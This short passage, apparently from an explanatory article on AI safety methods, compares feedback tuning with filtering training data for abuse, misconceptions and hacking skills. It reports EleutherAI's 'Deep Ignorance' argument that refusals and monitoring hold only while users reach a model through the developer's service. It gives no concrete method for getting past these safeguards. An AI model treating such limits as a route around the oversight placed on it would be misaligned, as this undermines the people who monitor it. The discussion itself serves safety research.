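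Feedback tuning works better than filtering the training data for insults, threats and other abuse in ordinary conversation. It also works better for common misconceptions, because a model has to have learned about a false belief to correct it. Neither method reduces covert stereotypes much.

Filtering would probably achieve less against hacking than it did in biology, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove. Developers will have to rely more on refusals and monitoring, but EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, argues that such measures can plausibly work only while users reach the model through the developer's own service.
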